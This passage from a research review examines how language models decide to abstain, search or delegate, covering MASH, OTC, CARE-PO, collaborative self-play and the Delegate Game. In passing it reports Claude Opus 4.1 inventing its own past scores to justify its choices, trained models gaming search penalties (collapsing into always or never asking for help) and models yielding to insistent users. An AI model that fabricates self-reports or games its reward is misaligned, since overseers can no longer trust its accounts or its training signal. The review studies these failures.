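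The researchers also tested whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. This requires access to the activations, so they used Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They took 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the low-confidence group's average activations from the high-confidence group's to get a direction that should correspond to confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model worked on 500 other questions.

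Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is strong evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two groups by how much more probability the model gave its best answer than it gave the fifth option, which was to abstain. The direction could therefore include a simple preference for or against that option. They intervened in only one model, and the evidence for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and another Qwen model comes from correlations and from telling the models what level of confidence to require.

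A model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain may still decide poorly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. With one point for a right answer and one lost for a wrong one, the option to abstain lowered its total from about 27 points per 100 questions to about 17. The prompt may partly explain this, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

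In the final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level, and otherwise to choose an option for seeking advice from an "oracle". The models never received any advice, and the researchers counted these choices as abstentions. A real oracle that was always right and could be consulted without penalty would be worth consulting whenever the model had any doubt. The experiment therefore shows how the models follow a cutoff, but not how they would use such an oracle.

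### The effect of wording

The instructions for that last experiment worked on GPT-4o but hardly at all on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions when the required confidence was 100%, and Gemma abstained reliably with that wording.

The rest of a conversation matters too. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models questions the models had previously got wrong, along with documents on the topic that didn't state the answer. In some versions, the conversation showed the assistant confidently stating the model's earlier wrong answer. In others, a user claimed to be certain of that answer and asked the model to confirm it.

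With the confident statement, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points. On most of the questions where it stopped abstaining, it gave the wrong answer it had just been shown. The insistent user had little effect on Gemma, but raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and by 21.1 points in a Qwen model. The fourth model, Nemotron, hardly ever abstained in any version. The question and documents were the same in every version, so a model's abstention rate on one prompt is a poor guide to its rate on another.

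The insistent version changed both the speaker and the request, so it can't show which mattered. Replies that the model can't confirm the user's claim may also count as abstentions, which could explain some of the increase. But insistence lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% even when the documents contained the answer. Pagadala and colleagues found that the model lost more of these correct answers to abstention than to agreeing with the user.

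### Fewer errors, but no more answers

Even perfect abstention does not increase the number of questions a model answers correctly. A model that knows the answers to 26 questions in 100 and abstains on the other 74 earns 26 points instead of losing 48, but the person asking still gets only 26 right answers. Gul and colleagues give this as a reason for their own method, which trains models to search rather than abstain.

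Outside information can help a model answer more questions correctly. When Wei and colleagues supplied documents with every question, their Llama model trained on the three-valued reward averaged 44.4% right answers, compared with 31.0% without documents. Its wrong answers fell slightly, from 20.5% to 18.8%. The model didn't have to decide whether the documents were worth getting.

An abstention can also serve as a signal to call another model. Mohamadi and colleagues first gave each MATH problem to the model they had trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers. Whenever a model abstained, they passed the problem to one trained with a lower penalty. This got 90.0% of the problems right, only slightly more than the 88.6% that the model trained with no penalty got right on its own. All the models were trained from the same original, so the later ones had little knowledge to add. Each had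 learned to decide whether to abstain based on its own chance of being right and the penalty for error, and its training did not take into account whether the next model could do better.

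## Charging for help during reinforcement learning

To learn when another source would do better, a model must be able to use that source during training. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) gave the model this access by having copies of it answer questions as a group, which they call collaborative self-play.

### Agents that share a reward

The group has three members, all run by the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The asker receives the question but has no search tool, so it asks two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Each helper replies from memory or searches first, and marks its reply as an answer or a hedge, which signals doubt. The asker then gives the final answer.

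In one example, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches and names an ironworks near Nancy. The other has no suitable tool and tentatively suggests Australia. The asker picks the confident answer, which is correct.

All three agents share one reward, the score of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search. Suppose a helper answering a biomedical question is right 80% of the time after searching PubMed, 30% after searching Wikipedia and 35% from memory. A helper answers confidently if it has searched and hedges if it hasn't. The asker trusts the more confident helper, or picks one at random if they sound equally confident.

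| Who searches | Chance that the final answer is right | Reward, with 0.05 deducted per search |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 0.35 |
| PubMed helper | 80% | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia helper | 30% | 0.25 |
| Both | 55% | 0.45 |

The group does best when the PubMed helper searches and the Wikipedia helper hedges. If the Wikipedia helper also sounds confident, it draws the asker away from the better answer, which lowers the reward even if there is no penalty for searching. This division of roles only works if the tools are good at different things. Eisenstein and colleagues show that when two tools are about equally useful, either helper could be the one to search, and the reward doesn't determine which.

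For each question, the researchers generated 32 group conversations and sorted them by the sequence of actions the agents took. They found the sequence with the highest average reward and trained the model to imitate the best conversation that followed it. Averaging makes the model less likely to copy a lucky guess.

They then tested each helper alone. The scores below are for the model before training, and measure on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the words of its answer match the reference answer. BioASQ's questions are biomedical, and PopQA's are about people and things that few readers look up.

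| Search tool | Questions | Score from memory | Score after searching | Share searched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | BioASQ | 0.41 | 0.51 | 23% |
| PubMed | PopQA | 0.16 | 0.13 | 19% |
| Wikipedia | BioASQ | 0.41 | 0.37 | 18% |
| Wikipedia | PopQA | 0.16 | 0.37 | 48% |

Before training, the model searched on at least 97% of these questions, even with the wrong tool. Training made it far more selective. The Wikipedia helper searched most often where searching helped most, but the PubMed helper searched almost as often on PopQA, where searching lowered its score, as on BioASQ, where searching raised it.

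The trained model could also search too little. On EntityQuestions, another set about obscure subjects, the Wikipedia helper searched on 36% of questions and scored 0.43. The untrained model searched on nearly all of them and scored 0.52.

In one variant of the training, the asker knew which helper had which tool. It could then trust the PubMed helper on biomedical questions no matter how confident that helper sounded, so the helpers had less reason to hedge honestly. As the researchers had predicted, the trained model became worse at separating answers it was likely to get right from ones it should hedge.

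Only searches reduced the reward, so the asker had no reason to avoid consulting the helpers, and it could not consult them in the final tests. The results therefore concern when a model should use a search tool, not when it should ask another agent.

### From free searches to a penalty

Other researchers train a single model to decide when to search. *Search-R1* (2025) describes a method that lets a model search as it reasons and rewards it only for a correct final answer. On average, the method outperformed systems that supply the model with retrieved documents, by 41% for one model and 20% for another. But the reward doesn't penalize searches, so the model has an incentive to search whenever doing so raises its chance of being right, however slightly.

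Gul and colleagues reran this training with a limit of three searches. Their model searched once on every question in Natural Questions. It averaged 3.00 searches on HotpotQA and 2.98 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require combining several facts.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (*Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, 2025) introduced a penalty for unnecessary searches called OTC, for "optimal tool calls". It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the model searches more, so a wrong answer earns 0 however little the model searches. They had also tried adding a separate reward for searching less, but the model then raised its total reward by searching less without getting the answer right. For example, if a right answer earned 1 and not searching earned 0.5, a wrong guess made without searching would still earn 0.5.

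The number of searches a question requires depends on what the model has already learned, and nobody knows it in advance. OTC estimates this number as the fewest searches the model has used in any correct attempt at the same question.

On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with OTC averaged 1.04 searches per question, compared with 3.28 under the same algorithm without the penalty. Accuracy was almost the same, at 44.6% with the penalty and 44.9% without it. OTC therefore removed the repeated searches, but the model still searched about once per question, probably even for many questions it could have answered from memory.

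Wang and colleagues combine accuracy and search use in a measure called tool productivity, which is the total number of right answers divided by the total number of searches. It is undefined for a model that never searches. Gul and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, in which they divide each right answer by one plus the number of searches behind it and average over all questions. A right answer therefore counts as 1 without a search, 1/2 after one search and 1/3 after two.

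This version penalizes help heavily. A model that answered every question alone with 31% accuracy would rank above one that searched once per question and got 60% right. Separate figures for accuracy and the number of searches are more useful to anyone who cares more about right answers than about saving searches.

### Three penalties for the same search

Gul and colleagues extended OTC into MASH ("Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-seeking"). They released it in October 2025 and revised it in April 2026, and it is on the program of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

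In MASH, the model makes 16 attempts at each training question. A wrong attempt earns 0. A correct one earns a share of the full reward that depends on its number of searches, m, and on n, the fewest searches in any correct attempt in the group. Gul and colleagues compare three penalties. If the model may search up to five times and at least one attempt has succeeded without searching, so that n is 0, a correct attempt with m searches earns:

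- lenient (the original OTC formula): cos(mπ/(2m + 5))
- exponential: 0.5^m
- strict: 0 if m is above 0

For one search, the lenient formula gives cos(π/7), or about 0.90.

| Searches in a correct attempt | Lenient | Exponential | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |

If every correct attempt used at least one search, an attempt that matched the lowest number keeps the full reward under all three. (On the two sets of multi-fact questions, the exponential version multiplies the reward by 0.8 for each extra search instead of 0.5.)

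Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right from memory and an 80% chance after one search, and another attempt has succeeded without searching. Answering from memory has an expected reward of 0.60. The expected reward for searching is 0.72 with the lenient penalty, 0.40 with the exponential one and 0 with the strict one, so searching is better than answering from memory only with the lenient penalty.

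On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the main experiments searched on 99.8% of questions with the lenient penalty. It answered 36% of questions from memory with the strict penalty and 35% with the exponential one.

The penalty also weakens as the model searches more. If the model searches in all 16 attempts, none succeeds without searching, so an attempt with one search receives no penalty. A model that drifts toward searching every time can therefore avoid the penalty meant to prevent this.

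The strict penalty can instead discourage useful searches. Consider a question that the model gets right 20% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. If eight other attempts in the group answer from memory, the chance that all eight fail is only 17%, so searching has an expected reward of about 0.15, less than the 0.20 for guessing. If only four others answer from memory, the expected reward for searching rises to about 0.37. Whether searching is the better choice therefore depends on how often the model currently answers from memory.

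### Practice before the penalty

A model has to try answering from memory to discover that it knows an answer, and it has to search to learn to search well. Gul and colleagues therefore gave the model some practice before reinforcement learning, a step they call a warm start.

A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, worked through 1,000 training questions from each set. For each question, it had to use exactly zero, one or two searches, with the number chosen at random. If any of five attempts was correct, a correct solution was kept. Otherwise, a wrong one was kept. The smaller model then learned to imitate these solutions, about 35% of which had wrong answers.

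The warm start didn't teach the model when to search. On Natural Questions, the warm-started model searched on 66% of the questions it had always got wrong before and 65% of those it had always got right. Any link between what the model knew and when it searched had to come from the later reinforcement learning.

Without the warm start, training often failed. Under the strict penalty, the model stopped searching altogether on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and its accuracy fell to 27% and 10%. The exponential penalty caused the same collapse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On Natural Questions, however, the strict penalty worked without a warm start, with 52% accuracy and 0.49 searches per question.

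*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns, in general terms, that a strong penalty early in training discourages a model from trying tools at all. One remedy is to let the model learn the task before training it to limit tool use. In *Act Wisely*, Yan (2026) reports that an image-reading agent trained in this order used tools far less often and became more accurate.

### Accuracy and number of searches

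The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the average number of searches per question.

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0%, 0 | 26.5%, 0 | 9.2%, 0 |
| Search-R1 | 57.3%, 1.00 | 56.3%, 3.00 | 45.4%, 2.98 |
| OTC | 58.9%, 1.00 | 44.8%, 0.81 | 39.6%, 1.57 |
| MASH, lenient | 59.8%, 1.00 | 55.4%, 1.14 | 46.0%, 1.60 |
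| MASH, exponential | 54.4%, 0.65 | 53.8%, 1.07 | 44.3%, 1.53 |
| MASH, strict | 56.4%, 0.64 | 53.3%, 1.10 | 46.2%, 1.64 |

Gul and colleagues highlight that MASH with the strict penalty was on average 7.6 percentage points more accurate than OTC on the multi-fact questions. The warm start seems responsible, because MASH with the lenient penalty uses the same reward as OTC and gained even more on HotpotQA. Without the warm start, the model searched exactly once on 80% of HotpotQA questions and got 40% of those right. With it, the model searched exactly once on 42% of the questions and got 58% of those right, and it searched two or more times on about a third.

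The penalty made the bigger difference on Natural Questions. Per 100 questions, the strict version of MASH made about 36 fewer searches than the lenient version and gave 3.4 fewer right answers. The strict version is better if avoiding about ten searches matters more than getting one more right answer.

The strict version also chose sensibly which questions to answer from memory. It got 57% of those right, while the model trained without a search tool got 26% of the whole set right. The gap is evidence of selection, like the gap between Hampton's monkeys' scores on tests they chose to take and tests they were forced to take.

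### Removing the search tool

Gul and colleagues removed the search tool and treated the model's search requests as abstentions. They used two measures to check whether these requests matched the model's knowledge. Abs(0) is the trained model's abstention rate on questions the untrained model got wrong in all ten attempts. Delta is Abs(0) minus the trained model's abstention rate on questions the untrained model always got right.

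A model that abstains on everything has an Abs(0) of 100% but a Delta of zero. A model that abstains at random also has a Delta of zero, but its Abs(0) is lower. A high Delta means the model abstains much more on questions it doesn't know than on those it does.

The strongest comparison is DPO, or direct preference optimization, the preference training described earlier.

| Training and question set | Right, of all | Right, of those answered | Abs(0) | Delta |
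|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, lenient: Natural Questions | 0.1% | 53.6% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| MASH, strict: Natural Questions | 20.9% | 57.4% | 85.4% | 66.1 |
| DPO: Natural Questions | 22.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 71.6 |
| OTC: HotpotQA | 12.6% | 64.5% | 95.3% | 41.4 |
| MASH, strict: HotpotQA | 17.3% | 59.9% | 91.2% | 60.3 |
| DPO: HotpotQA | 19.9% | 53.1% | 85.9% | 73.5 |

DPO has the higher Delta on both sets. But if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the strict version of MASH scores higher because it gives fewer wrong answers. It is slightly ahead on Natural Questions, with 5.4 points per 100 questions to DPO's 4.9, and clearly ahead on HotpotQA, with 5.7 to 2.3.

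The two results can differ partly because Delta leaves out every question that the untrained model got right only some of the time. Those questions make up 44% of Natural Questions and are the hardest to judge. The strict model gradually searched less on them as the untrained model's accuracy rose. The strict model tried to search on 75% of the questions that the untrained model got right one time in ten, 51% of those it got right half the time, and 27% of those it got right nine times in ten.

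### Other models and unfamiliar questions

Gul and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Under OTC, both searched exactly once on every question. Under MASH with the strict penalty, they answered 39% and 35% of questions from memory, and their accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than with OTC. None of these models is large, so it's unclear how the method would work on a leading system.

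How well the behavior carried over to new questions depended on the training set. The strict model trained on HotpotQA had a Delta of 52 on Natural Questions, compared with 66 for the one trained on Natural Questions and 68 for a DPO model trained on HotpotQA. The MASH model got 51% of Natural Questions right with its search tool restored, while the DPO model, which could only answer or abstain, got 24%.

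The strict model trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA did much worse. On Natural Questions, it tried to search on 40% of the questions the untrained model always got wrong and 40% of those it always got right. Its Delta was 0.05, so its searches had almost nothing to do with what it knew. The questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are highly artificial, and Gul and colleagues suspect that the model learned shortcuts that work only there. One such shortcut would be relying on a surface cue, such as a familiar type of question.

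### A helper that was always right

Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with one that returned the correct answer, to test whether a more reliable helper would give a clearer training signal.

Within 50 training steps, the model was asking for help on every question rather than selectively. This happened with all three penalties and on all three question sets.

The paper explains that always asking is an easy strategy to find. Under the lenient and exponential penalties, it earns some reward on every question. Under the strict penalty, it earns a reward on questions that no other attempt has answered correctly from memory, which are common early in training. The paper compares the result to the collapse into constant abstention under the three-valued reward.

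They conclude that the search tool's mistakes were essential to learning. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right from memory but only a 70% chance after a search, because some pages mislead it. It then does better answering from memory, even with no penalty for searching. A perfect helper never does worse than the model, so the penalty is the only reason not to ask.

In MASH, the penalty for asking for help disappears if every attempt at a question asks. The fewest requests in any correct attempt is then one, so a correct attempt that makes one request keeps the full reward. A model that always asks a perfect helper once therefore earns the maximum reward of 1 on every question, while a model that answers from memory with a 95% chance of being right can expect only 0.95. Gul and colleagues say the best policy would still be selective, but that is true only if the penalty still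 applies when no attempt answers from memory.

The penalty would return for that group if an attempt from memory succeeded, but a model that always asks no longer makes such attempts. Gul and colleagues say that training with a perfect helper would need better exploration to succeed. Keeping a record of the lowest number of searches from earlier in training, as Wang and colleagues do, might also help, because the penalty would then remain on any question the model had once answered alone.

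This failure matters when the help comes from experts or stronger models, which are often more reliable than three Wikipedia passages. Success with a flawed search tool doesn't show that the same training would teach a model when to ask an expert or a stronger model.

### A budget fixed before training

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, also object to measuring a model against its own attempts. The standard is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, so it keeps getting stricter as the model calls its tools less. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with OTC, it eventually made only 0.01 calls per attempt. By then nearly all its attempts had the same number of calls, so the penalty could no longer favor one over another. A standard set by the model's own attempts can therefore let it drift toward never using help as well as toward always using it.

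CARE-PO gives each task a fixed budget of calls, estimated before training from a successful solution. It also adds that solution to every group of attempts, so at least one attempt in each group uses tools. A tag in the prompt specifies low or high effort, and the penalty for each call is higher under the low-effort tag, so one trained model can use fewer calls or be more thorough on request.

On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that involve web searches and files, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 40.2% of tasks with 8.3 calls on average. After CARE-PO training, it succeeded on 43.8% with 4.4 calls at high effort, and on 39.8% with 3.4 calls at low effort. OTC reached 40.6% with 5.0 calls. But on four other question sets, the CARE-PO model was less accurate than the untrained one at both effort settings.

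The method avoids the collapse partly by lowering the reward when the model doesn't gather all the evidence. A correct answer from memory therefore counts as having used the whole budget. Suppose the budget is four calls and the prompt has no effort tag. A model that gathers all the evidence in two calls and answers correctly gets a reward of about 1.23, while one that answers correctly from memory gets 1. This makes sense for tasks that depend on a file or current information, but it also rewards the model for looking up what it already knows.

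### Can a search request stand for an abstention?

An earlier version of the MASH paper was titled *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*. The main advantage of penalizing each search is that nobody has to label what the model knows, because MASH needs only the correct answers to its training questions.

MASH still requires choosing a cutoff between known and unknown, because the penalty sets one. With the tool removed, the lenient version abstained on nearly all of Natural Questions and the strict one on 64%, although both started from the same model. Each MASH run also took about 100 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, while the slowest labeled method took less than five.

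The main drawback is that a search request doesn't show whether the search would have worked. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being right from memory and a 3% chance after searching. A failed search and a wrong guess both earn 0, so the reward favors searching even though the search is almost certainly a waste. Under the decision rule, abstaining would be better if each search carried even a small penalty.

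With the tool available, the model has to answer even when a search fails, because it has no option to abstain. On HotpotQA, the strict version searched two or more times on 36% of questions and got only 45% of those right.

The quality of the search tool also affects which requests count as abstentions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory, and a correct answer after one search keeps 0.8 of the reward. If the search tool leads to the right answer 95% of the time, searching has an expected reward of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for answering from memory, so the model should search. If the tool succeeds only half the time, the expected reward for searching falls to 0.40, and the model should answer from memory. Once the tool is removed, the model trained with the better tool abstains and the other answers, even though both would be right 60% of the time from memory. The models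 trained with a perfect helper are the extreme case, because they would abstain on every question, including those they could answer.

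## Testing whether models hand over the questions they would miss

MASH scores many attempts at each question to train a model to search. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether 17 models from 2024 and 2025 could already choose when to seek help without special training. His test, the Delegate Game, draws on experiments that let monkeys decline hard trials.

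The model first answers every question in a set alone, as its forced trials. In a new conversation, it sees a record of 50 of those questions. The record shows the model's answers and whether a teammate got each question right, but not whether the model did. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible.

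Delegating is a form of deferral because the teammate's answer becomes the final one. There is no penalty for delegating, so the model should do it whenever it is less likely than the teammate to be right. If the teammate has answered 30 of 50 questions correctly, the cutoff is about 60%. The teammate is simulated, so the experimenter can set its accuracy.

Ackerman used multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA set and short factual questions from the SimpleQA set. He also converted each set into the other's format, which made four sets in all.

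### Choices instead of statements

A model's statements about its own confidence don't count in the game. Models are trained on vast amounts of text in which people describe being sure or unsure, so they can produce convincing descriptions of confidence that are unrelated to whether they can answer correctly.

When the prompt allowed longer replies, Claude Opus 4.1 often justified its choice to answer or delegate by comparing its past score with the teammate's, and sometimes it made up its own score. In one reply it claimed 11 right answers out of 50 and delegated, while in others it claimed 32 and answered the question itself.

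Ackerman also asked models directly how likely they were to get each question right. Their stated confidence correlated more strongly with surface cues than their choices in the game did, and in most cases less strongly with their earlier uncertainty. The game therefore seems to be an improvement on asking.

### Holding surface cues constant

A model can delegate many of the questions it would get wrong without assessing whether it can answer them. Suppose a model is bad at chemistry and good at biology, and delegates a random 80% of chemistry questions and a random 20% of biology questions.

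| Subject | Questions | Right alone | Delegated, of those it gets right | Delegated, of those it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Biology | 100 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 32% | 68% |

Overall, the model delegates far more of the questions it would miss than of those it would answer correctly. The correlation between missing a question and delegating it is 0.36, where 0 means no link and 1 means that the model delegates exactly the questions it would miss. But within each subject there is no link, so the model can produce the overall correlation just by recognizing chemistry questions.

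Ackerman therefore used a partial correlation, which measures how much of the link remains when the surface cues are held constant. Roughly, it shows whether the model delegates more of the questions it had missed than of similar-looking questions it had answered correctly. In the example above, the partial correlation would be 0.

The cues for GPQA were the question's scientific field and its difficulty as rated by people. For SimpleQA they were the topic and the type of answer, such as a person or a number. Both sets of cues also included the question's length and the share of its characters that aren't letters. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's estimate of the percentage of college-educated people who would get the question right.

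### How well the models chose

Many models scored above zero, but none scored above about 0.3, and few did well on all four sets. Newer and more capable models tended to score higher. Scores did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions.

If a model would get half the questions right and delegates half of them, a correlation of 0.3 means that it delegates 65% of the questions it would miss and 35% of those it would get right. It is right on 65% of the questions it keeps, compared with 50% overall, so it clearly chooses better than chance. Its team score also depends on how well the teammate answers the questions it delegates.

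| Strategy | Team score, teammate right 50% of the time | Team score, teammate right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50% | 50% |
| Delegate everything | 50% | 70% |
| Choose with a correlation of 0.3 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Delegate exactly the questions it would miss | 75% | 85% |

With the better teammate, the model would do better to delegate everything. In the real game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team score ever beat the higher of the model's own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team score was well below the higher of the two, so the model would have done better by always answering or always delegating.

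### Acting on uncertainty and being right about it

A low score doesn't prove that a model ignores its confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, and it delegates the second half. It is using its confidence perfectly, but the correlation between delegating and being wrong is only 0.2, because it would have got about 40% of the delegated questions right and gets about 40% of the others wrong.

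The models in the game had this problem. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from a model's first test, the right answer had the higher probability only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. The models also changed their answers to nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer in the game, so their first-test results were sometimes out of date.

Ackerman's second measure replaces correctness with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and low when nearly all the probability is on one. The best model's score rose to nearly 0.5. The measure applies only to multiple-choice questions and models that return probabilities.

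The higher figure shows that a model acts on its uncertainty, not that it can detect its own errors. A model that always picks the same wrong option has low entropy, so it will answer a question that it should hand over. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found that even training may not remove this problem. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On topics outside the training data, the predictions mostly followed how consistently a model chose one option, whether or not that option was right. Ackerman's lower figure is therefore the relevant one for someone who wants help requests to catch errors.

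### Reluctance to delegate

Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate. But some hardly delegated at all, even when the teammate's record had no mistakes and delegating could only help.

The four OpenAI models leaned toward answering on nearly every question set, GPT-5 most strongly. Grok 3 leaned toward delegating. In several examples, it delegated to a teammate that had answered only 5 of 50 questions correctly, and its explanations were that the teammate might happen to know the answer.

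Ackerman scored this bias in two ways. The simpler score compares the questions a model kept and got wrong with those it delegated but would have got right, adjusted for the teammate's accuracy. This score can mislead. For example, a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right should never delegate to a teammate who is right 60% of the time, but the score counts the model's errors as overconfidence.

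The second score compares the model's probability for its best answer with the teammate's accuracy on each question. It measures the model's regret by adding up the gaps where the model chose wrongly, and shows which kind of mistake contributed more. This score is fairer, but it requires probabilities, which GPT-5 did not return, so the evidence of GPT-5's bias comes from the simpler score.

Reluctance to delegate also lowers a model's score on the main measure. Suppose a model would miss 50 questions in 100 and delegates 5. Even if it would have missed all 5, the correlation is only 0.23. Ackerman therefore suggests that GPT-5's poor result may be due more to its reluctance to delegate than to a lack of self-knowledge.

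He attributes the bias partly to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds to people. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, gives some support for this. The same general pattern appeared when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so the cause is probably not a failure to judge the teammate. A model rewarded for guessing, like the one Gao and colleagues trained for accuracy alone, could easily acquire this bias.

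A model's tendency to answer or abstain can vary between experiments, though. GPT-4o was one of the OpenAI models that leaned toward answering, yet it skipped more than half of its questions when Kumaran and colleagues let it abstain. They estimated that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Both experiments used multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, but Kumaran and colleagues' prompt urged caution, which probably explains part of the difference.

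### Cues that nobody listed

The models relied heavily on surface cues and often used them badly. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. An earlier interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet persistently delegated questions whose answer was a person, although its accuracy on them was about average.

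A partial correlation controls only for the cues the experimenter thought to include. Questions asking for an exact day may be harder than questions asking for a year, but the category "date" covers both. A model that responded to this difference would get credit for self-knowledge.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that some cues will probably always be missing from such a list. They instead estimate how well the question alone predicts a model's errors and subtract that from the total prediction performance. They found that existing techniques for predicting errors depend heavily on the question.

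Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar result on two other tests of self-knowledge. A simple classifier given only the input matched or beat the language models. They did not examine the Delegate Game, but the same check could be applied to it. If a separate program could predict a model's errors from the questions alone as well as the model's own choices do, those choices would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

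The first interim report contains a rough version of this check. Gemini 2.5 Pro read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's past results and guessed which new questions Sonnet would get right. These guesses predicted which questions Sonnet delegated, so Sonnet was probably responding to some of the same cues. But Sonnet's earlier correctness still predicted its delegation after controlling for Gemini's guesses and the other cues. This is better evidence than controlling for the listed cues alone can provide, but it covers only one model, in a version of the game where Sonnet could also see its past results.

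The control could also remove real information about what the model knows. Widely known facts appear more often in training text, so a model's guess at how many people know a fact could help predict whether the model knows it. The loss may be small in practice. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models' difficulty ratings barely predicted which questions they got wrong. Given one question a model got right and one it missed, the model rated the missed one as harder only about 55% of the time.

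Ackerman also tested for a version of response competition, the worry that a monkey presses the hint icon only because no picture attracts it. A model might likewise choose "delegate" because no answer stands out. In this test, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The selected models still generally chose better than chance, but the effect was smaller.

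### No way to abstain

Delegating is the only way to avoid a question in this game, so some delegations may be refusals. If models delegated only to avoid answering, a better teammate would not lead them to delegate more, but nearly all the models did delegate more to better teammates. The teammate's record may still affect only how many questions a model delegates, with the model selecting the ones it would otherwise refuse.

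Ackerman's other game gives some evidence for this. It had no teammate, and a model could either pass for 0 points or answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. The results were broadly similar, although passing followed the model's guess about what most people know more closely than delegating did. Since neither game offered both passing and delegating, we can't tell which delegated questions a model would rather have skipped.

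To give a model a reason to abstain, the Delegate Game would need a penalty for wrong answers as well as a pass button. The team currently loses nothing for a wrong answer, so passing could never score higher than delegating.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with models from 2026. Ackerman's 2026 slides for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* include tracking newer models under future work. Related tests give little reason to assume the upward trend has continued.

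*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares models' abstentions with the answers they gave earlier when forced to answer. The last column below shows its figures converted to the scale used above, without controlling for surface cues. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions on many subjects.

| Model and questions | Abstained where it had been right | Abstained where it had been wrong | Correlation |
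|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 65.1% | 84.6% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 62.2% | 75.1% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 14.1% | 16.9% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 78.1% | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 2.4% | 10.3% | 0.16 |

Gemma 4 abstained much less than Gemma 3 on both sets. It was less selective on SimpleQA and perhaps more selective on MMLU-Pro, where 500 questions are too few to be sure. The researchers ran it without its reasoning mode, which might have changed the result.

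*Nudgeability* (2026) tests how easily one inserted sentence can change a model's decision to delegate. Researchers interrupted the model's reasoning, added a sentence expressing either doubt or confidence, and let the model choose between answering and using a tool. In the median experiment with open models, the model delegated 20.6 percentage points more often after doubt than after confidence. Whether its choice changed on a question had little to do with whether it could solve that question alone. Doubt in the text therefore works like another surface cue, which a model's own reasoning can also produce.

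Judging a partner seems to be easier for some recent models. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gives models a partner's record and asks them whether to delegate a job, so they don't need to assess their own knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol made 10 wrong decisions out of 972, while Claude Sonnet 5 made 144 out of 970. If a model as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol still delegated the wrong questions in Ackerman's game, the most likely causes would be a poor estimate of its own chances or a habit of answering instead of delegating.

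## Agents that must ask a person for missing information

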